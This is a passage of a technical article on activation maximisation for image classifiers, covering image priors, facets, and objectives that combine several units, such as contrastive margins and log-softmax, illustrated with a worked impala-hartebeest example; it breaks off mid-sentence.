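# Synthesising images that activate or suppress several units of a neural network at once

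## How an image is synthesised for a single unit

Activation maximisation, often called feature visualisation, is a way of studying a trained neural network by constructing an input for it. A researcher picks one number that the network computes, starts from an arbitrary image, and changes the image step by step until that number is as large as possible. The final image is evidence about what makes the number large. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one class from a fixed list, and most published examples come from networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet classifiers usually have 1,000 classes, including many animals, some of which are hard to tell apart.

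Some variants of the method act on several units at once, either raising two activations together or raising one while keeping another low. Raising one while keeping another low might show how a classifier distinguishes similar-looking African antelopes such as the impala and the hartebeest. All of these variants reuse the single-unit procedure, so they have the same faults.

The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat a series of images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at particular positions and orientations. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) compare activation maximisation to that experiment and credit Erhan, Bengio and others with posing the problem for artificial networks in 2009.

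### What a classifier computes

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. CaffeNet, the network used for many of the early results, takes images of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the previous layer, using weights learned in training. A unit is any one of the computed numbers. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

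In a convolutional network, a layer applies each of its small filters at every position of the image, producing a map of responses called a channel. A researcher can maximise the response at one position or the average over the map, and both count as units. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which set the standard recipe, worked mostly with whole channels. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches, represents each patch by a list of numbers, and updates every list using all the others. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) treats one entry in the list as the counterpart of a channel and aggregates its value over all patches, so the same search can run on both architectures.

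The last layer holds one unit per class. The raw score of a class is its logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$s_i = \frac{\exp(a_i)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the logit of class $i$, and the sum runs over all classes. The softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves them unchanged. In a network with two classes and logits of 5 and 4, softmax gives the first class a probability of 73 per cent. If the second logit drops to 1, that probability rises to 98 per cent, although the first logit has not changed.

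The objective can be either a class's probability or its logit, the value before softmax. Olah and colleagues point out that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes unlikely, so the resulting image may contain little of the class itself. They got better-looking images from logits but did not commit to this explanation, since softmax may simply be harder to optimise through. Zhu and Cangelosi also use logits, because a high probability does not imply a high logit. The logit became the common choice, but its drawback is that no other class appears in the objective.

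### The search, step by step

A simpler way to study a unit is to search a large collection of photographs for those that activate it most. Nguyen and colleagues note that if a photograph of a bird on a branch activates the unit, we cannot tell whether the bird or the branch was responsible. They also note that the collection may not contain a picture that would show which, but optimisation can create one.

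The aim is to find an image $x^*$ that maximises $a(x)$, the activation of the chosen unit on the image $x$.

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the network on the image and read off the unit.
3. Work backwards through the network to obtain the gradient. For every colour value of every pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the unit would rise if that value rose slightly.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
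5. Return to step 2, and stop when the unit passes a chosen threshold or after a fixed number of steps.

Training uses the same backward calculation to adjust the weights while the images stay as they are. Here the weights stay as they are and the image changes. Most versions also subtract a penalty $R(x)$ that grows as the image becomes less natural, which gives the update rule

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

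The step sizes $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are set by trial and error. Setting $\epsilon_2$ to zero removes the penalty from the search. Gradient ascent guarantees only a local maximum, an image that no small change improves.

### Why the plain search ends in noise

Without a penalty, the method produces images that people cannot recognise. Nguyen and colleagues show one optimised for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit. It activates the unit strongly and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained static.

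The noise forms partly because the image has so many pixels. The gradient gives each of more than 150,000 values its own direction, and many tiny, uncoordinated changes can add up to a large change in the unit's activation without forming any shape. The network's architecture also contributes, because convolutional networks contain layers that shrink the maps by skipping or merging positions. Olah and colleagues show that each of these layers leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which the search then copies into the image. They add that nobody fully understands why the noise forms.

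A search that starts from a photograph has the same weakness. It can end in an adversarial example, an image that looks almost unchanged to a person but gets an entirely different label from the network. In an early case, a network labelled an altered photograph of a school bus "ostrich". Zhu and Cangelosi produce such images deliberately, by maximising the logit of a wrong class for thirty steps while limiting how much any pixel can change. The limit was 1 per cent of the brightness range for ResNet50V2, a convolutional network, and 5 per cent for a vision transformer. After such changes, a photograph of a ladybird was classified as a monarch butterfly. They demonstrate this on only three photographs and give no success rate, but the examples are enough to show that a high activation alone is weak evidence of what the unit responds to in ordinary pictures.

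### Image priors

An image prior keeps the search near natural-looking images. The simplest kind is the penalty $R(x)$, which *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) interprets in terms of probability. The image that maximises $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $\exp(a(x) - \lambda R(x))$. Choosing a penalty therefore amounts to assuming that natural images occur with probability proportional to $\exp(-\lambda R(x))$. This assumption is crude when $R(x)$ is a simple formula, and much of the method's history consists of attempts to find a better prior.

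The earliest penalties acted on extreme pixel values or on differences between neighbouring pixels, a quantity called total variation. Others blurred the image slightly at each step. With $r$ standing for the blur, the update becomes

$$x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

and $r$ can be any operation, even one that has no gradient. Smoothing suppresses noise and genuine edges alike. Random transformations do less damage: the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image a little before each step, so that a pattern whose effect depends on exact pixel positions stops paying off while a robust shape survives. Olah and colleagues shifted by up to 16 pixels, scaled by up to 5 per cent, rotated by up to 5 degrees, and then shifted again by up to 8 pixels.

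These measures improve local texture but not the overall composition. Bell-pepper images made this way tend to contain several fragments of pepper scattered about the frame. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network ever learned the whole pepper or only its shiny green skin. We cannot tell from the image alone, because the fragments may equally result from the search, which can add another patch of skin more easily than it can assemble a whole pepper.

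A different approach changes the variables of the search. Any image is a sum of waves, some coarse and some fine, and the Fourier transform converts between pixels and the coefficients of those waves. The search can adjust the coefficients, so that each change affects the whole picture. As Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write it,

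$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot w)$$

where $z$ holds the coefficients, $w$ multiplies each one so as to favour the coarse waves, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the result back into pixels. No image becomes impossible under this scheme. What changes is the direction of steepest ascent, which now leads through smoother images. Olah and colleagues, who introduced the approach, combined it with a correction for the correlation between colours and with random transformations, and ran 2,560 steps. They could not say for certain whether the change of variables merely speeds up the search or also sends it to different peaks.

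That method works on older convolutional networks but fails on deeper ones. Fel and colleagues synthesised images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer and found that they had far more energy in the fine waves than ImageNet photographs do. Images synthesised for VGG, an older and simpler network, did not have this excess. To correct it, they developed MACO, which splits each coefficient into a magnitude, the strength of the wave, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural photographs and searches only over the phases. They chose to do this because, in earlier experiments, people recognised objects by phase much more than by magnitude.

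MACO needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise. In a test on a transformer called FlexiViT, the logit reached about 5 with both transformations and 11.7 without them. Removing them also made the images less like real photographs, raising the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how far two sets of images differ, from 208 to 325. Natural appearance trades off against high activation, so the makers of every published image have chosen a compromise between the two.

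Generator networks restrict the search more tightly. A generator turns a short code into an image. For a method called DGN-AM, which Nguyen and colleagues describe at length, the code has 4,096 numbers, and training teaches the generator $G$ to rebuild ImageNet pictures from the activity of one of CaffeNet's hidden layers. The search then moves through codes $h$:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(G(h_t))}{\partial h_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(h_t)}{\partial h_t}$$

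The gradient passes back through the classifier and then through the generator. Each number in the code affects many pixels, so pixels change together and the resulting images show whole objects in plausible colours. However, the images for a given unit lack variety and resemble the nine photographs that activate it most. A successor, Plug and Play Generative Networks, improved the variety by replacing the hand-made penalty on the code with a learned one and adding a little noise at each step. With any learned prior, it can be unclear whether a detail in the image comes from the classifier or the generator.

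Diffusion models are the newest source of priors. Such a model learns to remove noise from images, and can make a new picture by starting from pure noise and cleaning it in many small steps. *DEXTER* keeps the image model fixed and searches for a prompt: *DEXTER* (2025) sends gradients back through the image generator Stable Diffusion into a learnable text prompt, until the resulting picture activates the chosen units. A prompt can express only what text can express. Zhou and colleagues argue that this excludes many hidden units, whose preferred patterns have no good verbal description, and they let the unit steer the cleaning steps directly. Their sampler aims at the distribution

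$$q(x) \propto p(x)\exp(\beta\, a(x))$$

where $p(x)$ is the diffusion model's estimate of how probable the image is and $\beta$ sets the strength of the unit's influence.

This procedure draws samples, whereas older ones search for a maximum, and the resulting images can be very different. Suppose the prior were a simple bell curve in every pixel, centred on grey. The most probable image would be plain grey, but hardly any image drawn from that prior would look like it. Similarly, an image found by maximising a unit's activation can be unlike everything that normally activates the unit.

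### Facets

A single peak may also show only part of what a unit responds to, because many units respond to several distinct kinds of image, called facets. One hidden unit in CaffeNet responds to both human faces and lion faces. In GoogLeNet, the convolutional network that Olah and colleagues studied, one unit responds to several types of ball, and another to cats, foxes and car bodies. Activation maximisation tends to produce similar images even when it starts from different random noise, so ten runs may still show only one facet.

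The usual remedies are to start the search from averages of different groups of training photographs, or to optimise a batch of images together, with a term that rewards differences among them. The second remedy corrected one misreading. A single image had suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes, but the batch contained images without eyes, and dataset examples confirmed that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. However, rewarding differences can also introduce features unrelated to the unit, and no one has a principled way to decide how different two images should be.

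### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The 2017 Fourier method is still commonly used on convolutional networks. Zhu and Cangelosi ran it for 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks and on ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer. All four networks produced red and black spots for the ladybird class. MobileNet, the smallest network, tended to fill the frame with repeated insects, while the transformer's images were diffuse and lacked clear outlines. They report that the search gets harder as models grow, especially for large transformers.

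A medical study, *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026), uses much the same procedure on a convolutional network, with 2,048 steps and somewhat stronger rotations. It targets features from a sparse autoencoder. This is an auxiliary network that represents a layer's activity with a large set of new units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers increasingly prefer these features to the original units, which often respond to several unrelated things.

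MACO has become a common starting point for transformers. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) applies it to DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The optimisation starts from photographs that already activate the target strongly, which is itself a strong prior, and runs for 1,024 gradient steps.

Another recent method, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), records how the activations in each channel are distributed for real photographs of a class, then optimises an image to have a similar distribution instead of maximising activation. Görgün et al. also fed the synthesised images back into the network to see whether it assigned them to the intended class, a check that earlier papers often omitted. The table gives the percentage of images classified as intended.

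| Network | Fourier recipe | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 99.9 |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5 | 9.2 | 99.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1 | 66.1 | 100.0 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3 | 44.3 | 99.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0 | 24.9 | 89.6 |

Taken at face value, these results mean that most images optimised for a class logit were not classified as that class by the network used to make them. VITAL's near-perfect scores come from an easier task, because it has photographs of the right class to copy from. The figures for the older methods come from a competitor's runs and are hard to reconcile with those of Fel and colleagues, who found that six other classifiers assigned MACO images from a ResNet to the intended class between 82 and 97 per cent of the time. The two teams used different versions of the network and different image sizes (224 and 512 pixels across), and neither team explains the gap,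 so it would be rash to favour either set of figures. Checking whether the network assigns an image to the intended class takes a single pass through the network, and a class image published without this check deserves less trust.

Diffusion priors are the other active line of research. Zhou and colleagues tested their diffusion-based method on 100 features of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, after tuning each method they compared to reach similar activation. Their method scored 0.58 on one automatic measure of image quality, against 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for a method that optimises prompts. On a second measure it nearly tied with the prompt method, at 6.78 to 6.75. Both measures rate how good a picture looks, which favours any method built on a diffusion model. The sampler also needs more time and memory than ordinary optimisation. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*,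 also use a diffusion model, but they produce preferred images by editing a latent code directly, without a separate search for each image. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) runs gradient ascent on features inside diffusion models themselves.

### Hartebeest and impala

None of these priors addresses a problem with the objective. Nguyen and colleagues note that raising one unit's activation may also raise that of others in the same layer, sometimes above the target's. They give the example of an image optimised for the "hartebeest" logit, which is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well because the two animals look alike. They do not report how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible. It differs from the failures that Görgün and colleagues describe, in which stray features led the network to predict classes unrelated to the intended one.

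A better prior would not help, because even a flawless photograph of a hartebeest shows horns, a tan coat and slender legs, which probably also raise the impala logit. An image is selective if it activates one unit more than every other unit in its layer. Maximising a logit does not guarantee a selective image, and even in a selective image, most of the score may come from features the two antelopes share. The update rule contains the hartebeest logit and a penalty for unnatural pictures but no term for the impala, so nothing in it steers the search towards the features that distinguish the hartebeest.

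## Objectives that combine several units

To account for the impala unit when synthesising an image for the hartebeest unit, or vice versa, a researcher replaces the single activation in the update rule with a function of several activations. This changes the direction of the gradient, but the rest of the procedure stays the same. Several functions are possible, some borrowed from research on adversarial examples, and they can produce quite different images on the same network.

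### Sums and differences

A weighted sum is the simplest choice:

$$\sum_k c_k\, a_k(x)$$

A simple objective for several units is the weighted sum $\sum_k c_k a_k(x)$, where $a_k(x)$ is the activation of unit $k$ on the image $x$ and $c_k$ is its chosen weight. Positive weights favour images that activate the units together. The gradient of $a_i + a_j$ is the sum of the two gradients, so a change to the image that raises both units increases both terms, and the search tends towards features that activate both. Some versions also take account of the angle between the layer's activations and the direction given by the weights.

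If one unit rises easily, the sum of two units' activations can be large while the other unit stays near zero. For two classes, one remedy is to add the logarithms of their probabilities instead of their logits, because the logarithm of a probability near zero is a large negative number. Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so the sum of the logarithms is highest when each class has a probability of one half.

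Contrastive activation maximisation gives the rival a negative weight:

$$a_i(x) - \lambda\, a_j(x)$$

Nguyen and colleagues suggest an objective of this kind for the impala and the hartebeest, though they describe it only in words and do not discuss the weight $\lambda$, which sets how much a change in the hartebeest unit counts relative to an equal change in the impala unit. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a change that lowers the impala unit by 1 improves the objective only if it lowers the hartebeest unit by more than 2. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary activation maximisation. With a very large $\lambda$, the objective depends almost entirely on lowering the hartebeest unit, which a picture of a teapot may do as well as a picture of an impala.

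The weight $\lambda$ means little unless the units share a scale. If one hidden channel ranges from 0 to 50 over ordinary photographs and another from 0 to 2, the second hardly affects their unweighted difference. An easy correction is to divide each activation by its standard deviation over a set of photographs, which makes a given $\lambda$ roughly comparable across pairs of units. Many networks also set negative hidden activations to zero, so a rival channel already at zero cannot fall any further. Logits usually have no such floor, so a difference of logits can keep rising as the rival falls, even if the target logit does not increase.

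Two logits are easier to compare than two hidden channels, because the usual softmax training loss depends on the differences between them. The loss only compares logits from the same image, so a hartebeest logit of 12 has no fixed meaning from one image to the next. *Fast Single-Class Classification and the Principle of Logit Separation* (2017) gives a small example. An image of class 1 has logits of $2\alpha$ for class 1 and $\alpha$ for class 2, while an image of class 2 has logits of $-2\alpha$ and $-\alpha$. A large enough $\alpha$ makes the loss as small as one likes, yet the class 2 logit is higher on the class 1 image.

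### What cancels at the last layer

In most classifiers each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it. If $h(x)$ stands for those numbers, then

$$a_i = w_i \cdot h(x) + b_i$$

where $w_i$ holds the weights of class $i$ and $b_i$ is a constant called the bias. Subtracting the same expression for class $j$ gives the margin:

$$a_i - a_j = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h(x) + (b_i - b_j)$$

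The biases do not depend on the image, so they drop out of the gradient. This leaves one direction, $w_i - w_j$, and the margin grows as $h(x)$ extends further along it. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), a study of attacks that push a photograph into a chosen wrong class, arrives at the same direction. A feature that both classes weight equally contributes nothing to the margin, however strongly it is present. This makes the difference attractive for comparing similar classes, but when both classes are animals, the image can lose the shared features that make it recognisable as an animal.

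Suppose the last layer receives just three features: antelope body, long face and lyre-shaped horns. Their weights are (4, 0, 2) for the impala class, (4, 2, 0) for the hartebeest and (1, 0, 3) for the gazelle, and all biases are zero. The features cannot be negative, and the feature vector $h$ must have length 1, to represent the limit on how much an image can contain. A weighted sum of the features is then largest when those with negative weights are zero and the rest are proportional to their weights.

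| Objective | Body, face, horns | Impala logit | Hartebeest logit | Gazelle logit | Probability of impala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impala | 0.89, 0, 0.45 | 4.47 | 3.58 | 2.24 | 0.66 |
| Impala − hartebeest | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.26 |
| Impala − 0.5 × hartebeest | 0.71, 0, 0.71 | 4.24 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 0.67 |
| Impala + hartebeest | 0.94, 0.24, 0.24 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 1.65 | 0.48 |

Maximising the impala logit alone gives an image that is mostly body, which also raises the hartebeest logit. Subtracting the whole hartebeest logit removes the body, because the two logits' body weights of 4 cancel, and leaves a pair of horns. The margin over the hartebeest rises from 0.89 to 2, as the objective required, but the network would now classify the image as a gazelle, because the gazelle logit weights horns more heavily than the impala logit does. Halving the penalty avoids this by keeping some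 of the body. It also gives the horns more room and slightly raises the impala's probability.

With these weights, the gazelle logit exceeds the impala logit once $\lambda$ passes 5/6. Nobody could know this threshold in advance for a real network, where 998 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would be outside the objective. It is more practical to try several values of $\lambda$ and check the logits of all the classes each time.

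The example simplifies a real network by setting each feature independently. In a real search, the features come from an image, and an image prior may be unable to produce horns without a head. A body can then reappear in the picture even though the objective doesn't reward it. We can use cancellation to work out which features the objective rewards, but the finished image may contain others.

### The strongest rival, and a rival with a threshold

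One way to deal with the gazelle is to subtract whichever rival is currently strongest:

$$a_i(x) - \max_{j \neq i} a_j(x)$$

This quantity is positive exactly when the network assigns the image to class $i$, so it rewards a selective image directly. The formula is best known from work on adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give it with the sign reversed and credit it to Carlini and Wagner. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) still uses it and notes that it has no upper limit.

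In the antelope example, the strongest-rival objective happens to produce the same image as $\lambda = 0.5$ because of the chosen weights, but the way the search gets there is typical. While the hartebeest is the strongest rival, the search adds horns. If it adds too many, the gazelle becomes the strongest rival and the gradient changes to favour the body. The best point is where the two rivals tie, at 2.83 each. This objective doesn't require choosing $\lambda$, but its gradient depends on only one rival at a time and can change abruptly when a different rival becomes the strongest.

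Subtracting the average of all the rivals would avoid the jumps, but the closest rival would count for less. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compare these options for heatmaps, which mark the parts of a photograph that influence a class score. They object that subtracting the average ignores differences among the rivals, and that subtracting only the strongest rival ignores all the others. In the example, the average gives the gazelle as much weight as the hartebeest, although the hartebeest is a much closer competitor. The resulting image has fewer horns, and the impala's probability is 0.62, lower than when the impala's logit was the whole objective. With 999 rivals, the hartebeest would get about a thousandth of the penalty.

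A different modification leaves the rival alone until it becomes too strong:

$$a_i(x) - \mu \max\bigl(0,\ a_j(x) - \tau\bigr)$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the highest rival activation that carries no penalty, and $\mu$ sets how severe the penalty is above it. With $\mu = 1$ and $\tau = 3$, the antelope search settles where the hartebeest logit is 3. The impala then has a logit of 4.32 and a probability of 0.68. Lowering the hartebeest logit further would not reduce the penalty, so this penalty suits pairs of classes that share most of their appearance. However, $\tau$ refers to the level of a single logit, which is hard to compare across images. For hidden units, a researcher can set the threshold from the activations that ordinary photographs produce.

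A close relative in the attack literature puts the threshold on the lead instead. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation of a software library, gives the function

$$\max\Bigl(\max_{j \neq i} a_j(x) - a_i(x) + \kappa,\ 0\Bigr)$$

which the attack minimises. It reaches zero once class $i$ leads every rival by at least $\kappa$. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes $\kappa$ as the smallest lead that the attacker wants. In an attack, the remaining effort can then go into making the change to the photograph smaller. In image synthesis it could go into the prior, so that the picture becomes more natural once the class has a sufficient lead.

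### Softmax and its logarithm

Softmax brings in all the rivals at once. The probability $p_i$ is itself a possible objective, and so is its logarithm:

$$\log p_i = a_i - \log \sum_j \exp(a_j)$$

Both rewards rise when class $i$ gains on the others. To find the gradient of the logarithm, differentiate the second term. Each $\exp(a_j)$ contributes $\exp(a_j)\nabla a_j$, and the outer logarithm divides the total by $\sum_k \exp(a_k)$. But $\exp(a_j)$ divided by that sum is simply $p_j$, so

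$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla a_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla a_j$$

The sum runs over every class, including $i$. Moving the $i$ term to the front and using the fact that the rivals' probabilities add up to $1 - p_i$ gives a more revealing form:

$$\nabla \log p_i = (1 - p_i)\Bigl(\nabla a_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{p_j}{1 - p_i} \nabla a_j\Bigr)$$

The fractions inside the brackets add up to 1, so the objective subtracts an average of the rivals, weighted in proportion to their current probabilities. Wang and Wang propose the same average for heatmaps and prove that, for gradient-based heatmaps, using it amounts to explaining the probability instead of the logit. *The Z-loss* (2016), a paper on training losses, makes the related observation that the coefficients of the log-softmax gradient sum to zero over all the logits, reflecting the competition between them.

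In the antelope example, the weighting changes with the image. On the image for the impala alone, the hartebeest has 79 per cent of the rivals' probability and the gazelle 21 per cent. The expression in brackets then has coefficients of +1.38 for the horns, −1.59 for the long face and +0.62 for the body. On the horns-only image that the network would classify as a gazelle, the gazelle has 95 per cent of the rivals' probability. The coefficients are then +2.86 for the body and −0.86 for the horns, so the search would put the body back. The search ends with logits of 4.38, 3.15 and 2.64 and an impala probability of 0.68, the highest that any permitted image can reach.

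With only two classes, the rival's probability is $1 - p_i$ and the gradient becomes

$$\nabla \log p_i = (1 - p_i)(\nabla a_i - \nabla a_j)$$

The gradient points in the same direction as that of the plain margin, but its length depends on how large the margin already is. The factor that scales it is 0.5 when the logits are equal, 0.12 at a margin of 2, and 0.0025 at a margin of 6. *Logit Margin Matters* reports that the gradient fades out at a margin of about 6, and treats this as a defect because the attacks in that paper benefit from a wider margin. For image synthesis the fading may be useful, because it gives the image prior more influence than the class objective once the class is clearly ahead. The plain margin is better suited to exaggerating whatever separates two classes.

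The point at which the gradient fades depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling all of them changes no classification but makes every probability more extreme. Croce and Hein attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p_i$ for the correct class. The gradient was exactly zero at almost every pixel, and the attack failed. It worked once they divided the logits by a constant.

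That failure happened at the start of an attack, on photographs that the network already classified with near certainty. A search that begins from noise meets the problem only at the end. The same limitation applies to another of their results, an average over 43 networks. Accuracy under attack was 54.00 per cent with cross-entropy and 49.46 per cent with the strongest-rival objective (lower means a more effective attack). The choice of objective therefore matters for gradient searches, but we cannot infer from these figures which one gives the better picture.

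Croce and Hein remove the dependence on scale by dividing the strongest-rival margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Their ratio would need changing before use in synthesis, because once class $i$ has the highest logit, the ratio reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the two closest rivals tie, even if class $i$ is barely ahead of them.

### The dispute over logits and probabilities

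Most class images are made by maximising logits, even though log-softmax includes every rival class and needs no $\lambda$. This preference goes back at least to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They maximised the raw class score, with a penalty on the squared pixel values, because a search can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of other classes. They also tried maximising the probability, and took the poor images that resulted as confirmation of this reasoning. The evidence is weak, since other causes could have produced the same images.

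One possible explanation is that optimising through softmax is difficult. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues tried a standard remedy based on the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, the second term of log-softmax. In their experience, it worked no better than optimising the raw probability.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, defend the probability. They start from the joint probability of an image and a class, which is the probability of the image multiplied by the probability of the class given the image:

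$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first term is an image prior. A classifier's softmax output is its estimate of the probability in the second term, so a search for likely images of a class should follow the gradient of log-softmax. Following the logit's gradient instead has worked in practice, they say, but it is not the right term under this scheme. They suggest that ill-conditioned optimisation, and not the inclusion of other classes, may explain the poor results with plain softmax. The gradient of a probability is

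$$\nabla p_i = p_i \nabla \log p_i$$

and the factor $p_i$ is close to zero when the search begins. If a noise image gives all 1,000 ImageNet classes about the same probability, the gradient is a thousand times shorter than that of log-softmax. Nguyen and colleagues found that log-softmax worked well and recommended it for later work.

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues add that maximising softmax or log-softmax across a layer yields selective images, containing only features that belong to the target unit. "Only" is too strong, because log-softmax keeps a shared feature if it raises the target unit relative to some other rival. In the antelope example, the best log-softmax image is still mainly body (0.79, against 0.62 for the horns), even though the hartebeest gives the body as much weight as the impala does. Applying softmax to a hidden layer is also a problem because training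 never treated those activations as competing classes, and the result depends on their arbitrary scale.

The formula for $\nabla p_i$ helps separate the two explanations. At any given image, the gradients of the probability and of its logarithm point in the same direction and differ only in length. Ill-conditioning can therefore explain why softmax does worse than log-softmax, but not why both might do worse than the logit. If ill-conditioning were the only problem, using the logarithm should have fixed it, but Olah and colleagues found that it did not. Yet suppression of the alternatives should harm log-softmax too, and Nguyen and colleagues used log-softmax to produce some of the most realistic images of their time.

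Much of the disagreement probably comes from the image prior. Nguyen and colleagues searched through a generator that mostly produces object-like pictures, which leaves less room to lower the rival classes' logits with meaningless texture. Olah and colleagues write that a strong generative prior fixes this problem and that probabilities can then be a principled objective, so the two groups disagree less than their recommendations suggest. The logit is the safer starting point when the only prior is a smoothness penalty or random transformations, but there is a good case for log-softmax with a strong generator.

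Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, offer an interpretation that may explain why the prior matters. Rearranging the definition of log-softmax gives

$$a_i = \log p_i + \log \sum_j \exp(a_j)$$

Srinivas and Fleuret treat $\exp(a_i)$ as proportional to the classifier's implicit estimate of the joint probability of the image and class $i$. The sum over all classes then estimates the probability of the image alone. On this reading, maximising a logit already includes a kind of prior, because the second term is high for images that strongly activate at least one class. That would explain why logits do better when there is little other prior, and why a generator removes their advantage, though neither group tested this.

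Some indirect support comes from experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Srinivas and Fleuret trained a network so that its implicit model of images matched real images more closely, which made its gradients clearer and more useful as explanations. Making the match worse had the opposite effect. Accuracy fell from 78.01 to 72.20 per cent with the closer match. These experiments tested gradients on existing photographs, not synthesised images. Srinivas and Fleuret also conclude that activation maximisation may be of limited use for understanding how a classifier distinguishes between classes, because it draws on this implicit model.

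### A change that no prediction reveals

A more basic objection to using a logit alone is that adding any function $g(x)$ of the image to every logit changes each logit's gradient by $\nabla g(x)$ but leaves every probability the same. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a logit is meaningless on its own.

In the antelope classifier, this effect can be bad enough that a search for the impala produces a hartebeest. Adding 5 to every class's weight for the long face changes the impala's weights to (4, 5, 2), the hartebeest's to (4, 7, 0) and the gazelle's to (1, 5, 3), but the network still gives every image the same probabilities as before. Maximising the impala logit now produces an image that is mostly long face, with a logit of 6.71 for the impala and 7.60 for the hartebeest.

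*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the same weakness on a real network, again using heatmaps. An alteration to VGG19, a version of VGG, did not change its probabilities or the heatmaps based on them, but it badly distorted the heatmaps based on logits, which then highlighted the upper left corner of the picture. The alteration was deliberate, and there is no reason to expect such an extreme effect from ordinary training.

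Milder differences appear in ordinary networks. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) finds that heatmaps for similar classes, such as dog breeds or kinds of elephant, look much alike when based on logits but rather different when based on probabilities. *Score-CAM* (2019) gives the example of a photograph of a dog and a cat, where the "cat" heatmap based on logits covers both animals, while the one based on softmax separates them.

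Wang and Wang give a more quantitative example, using a photograph of a black-footed albatross. The network gave that class a probability of 0.221 and gave the northern fulmar, a similar seabird, 0.731. They blurred the regions that a heatmap marked as evidence against the albatross, which should have raised its probability. With a standard heatmap based on the albatross logit, the probability fell to 0.013, but with their contrastive version it rose to 0.835. This is one illustrative photograph, and the heatmap results don't show what a synthesised image would look like. They show that the gradient of a single logit can fail to pick out what separates two similar classes, and activation maximisation follows that gradient at every step.

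The shift does not affect objectives built only from differences between logits, such as the margin with $\lambda = 1$, the strongest-rival objective, softmax and log-softmax. It does affect a weighted difference with any other $\lambda$, because a fraction $1 - \lambda$ of the added function remains after the subtraction. In the altered antelope network, the objective with $\lambda = 0.5$ rewards the long face instead of penalising it, and the impala's probability drops from 0.67 to 0.50. The halved penalty worked in the original example because it kept part of the impala's own logit, but keeping that part also makes the objective sensitive to changes that have no effect on the network's predictions.

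## Activating units together, and one unit without the others

The best-known images made for two units at once combine largely unrelated classes. Activating CaffeNet's "castle" and "candles" units together produces something like a castle on fire, and activating "piano" with "candles" produces a candle on a piano. Nguyen and colleagues, who show both images in their 2019 survey, made them with DGN-AM, the generator-based search from *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016).

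### Two classes in one picture

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues presented such pairs mainly as a way of making art, but they also found that one unit often dominates a plain sum. If the "bell pepper" unit is easier to raise than the "candle" unit, the final image contains a bell pepper and no candles. They therefore added a penalty on the gap between the two activations. Leaving out the small penalty on the generator's code, the objective is

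$$a_i(x) + a_j(x) - \gamma\,|a_i(x) - a_j(x)|$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose one image gives the pepper unit 20 and the candle unit 2, while another gives both units 10. The plain sum favours the pepper, by 22 to 20. With $\gamma = 0.2$ the balanced image scores higher, by 20 to 18.4.

While $a_i$ is the larger activation, the gradient of this objective is

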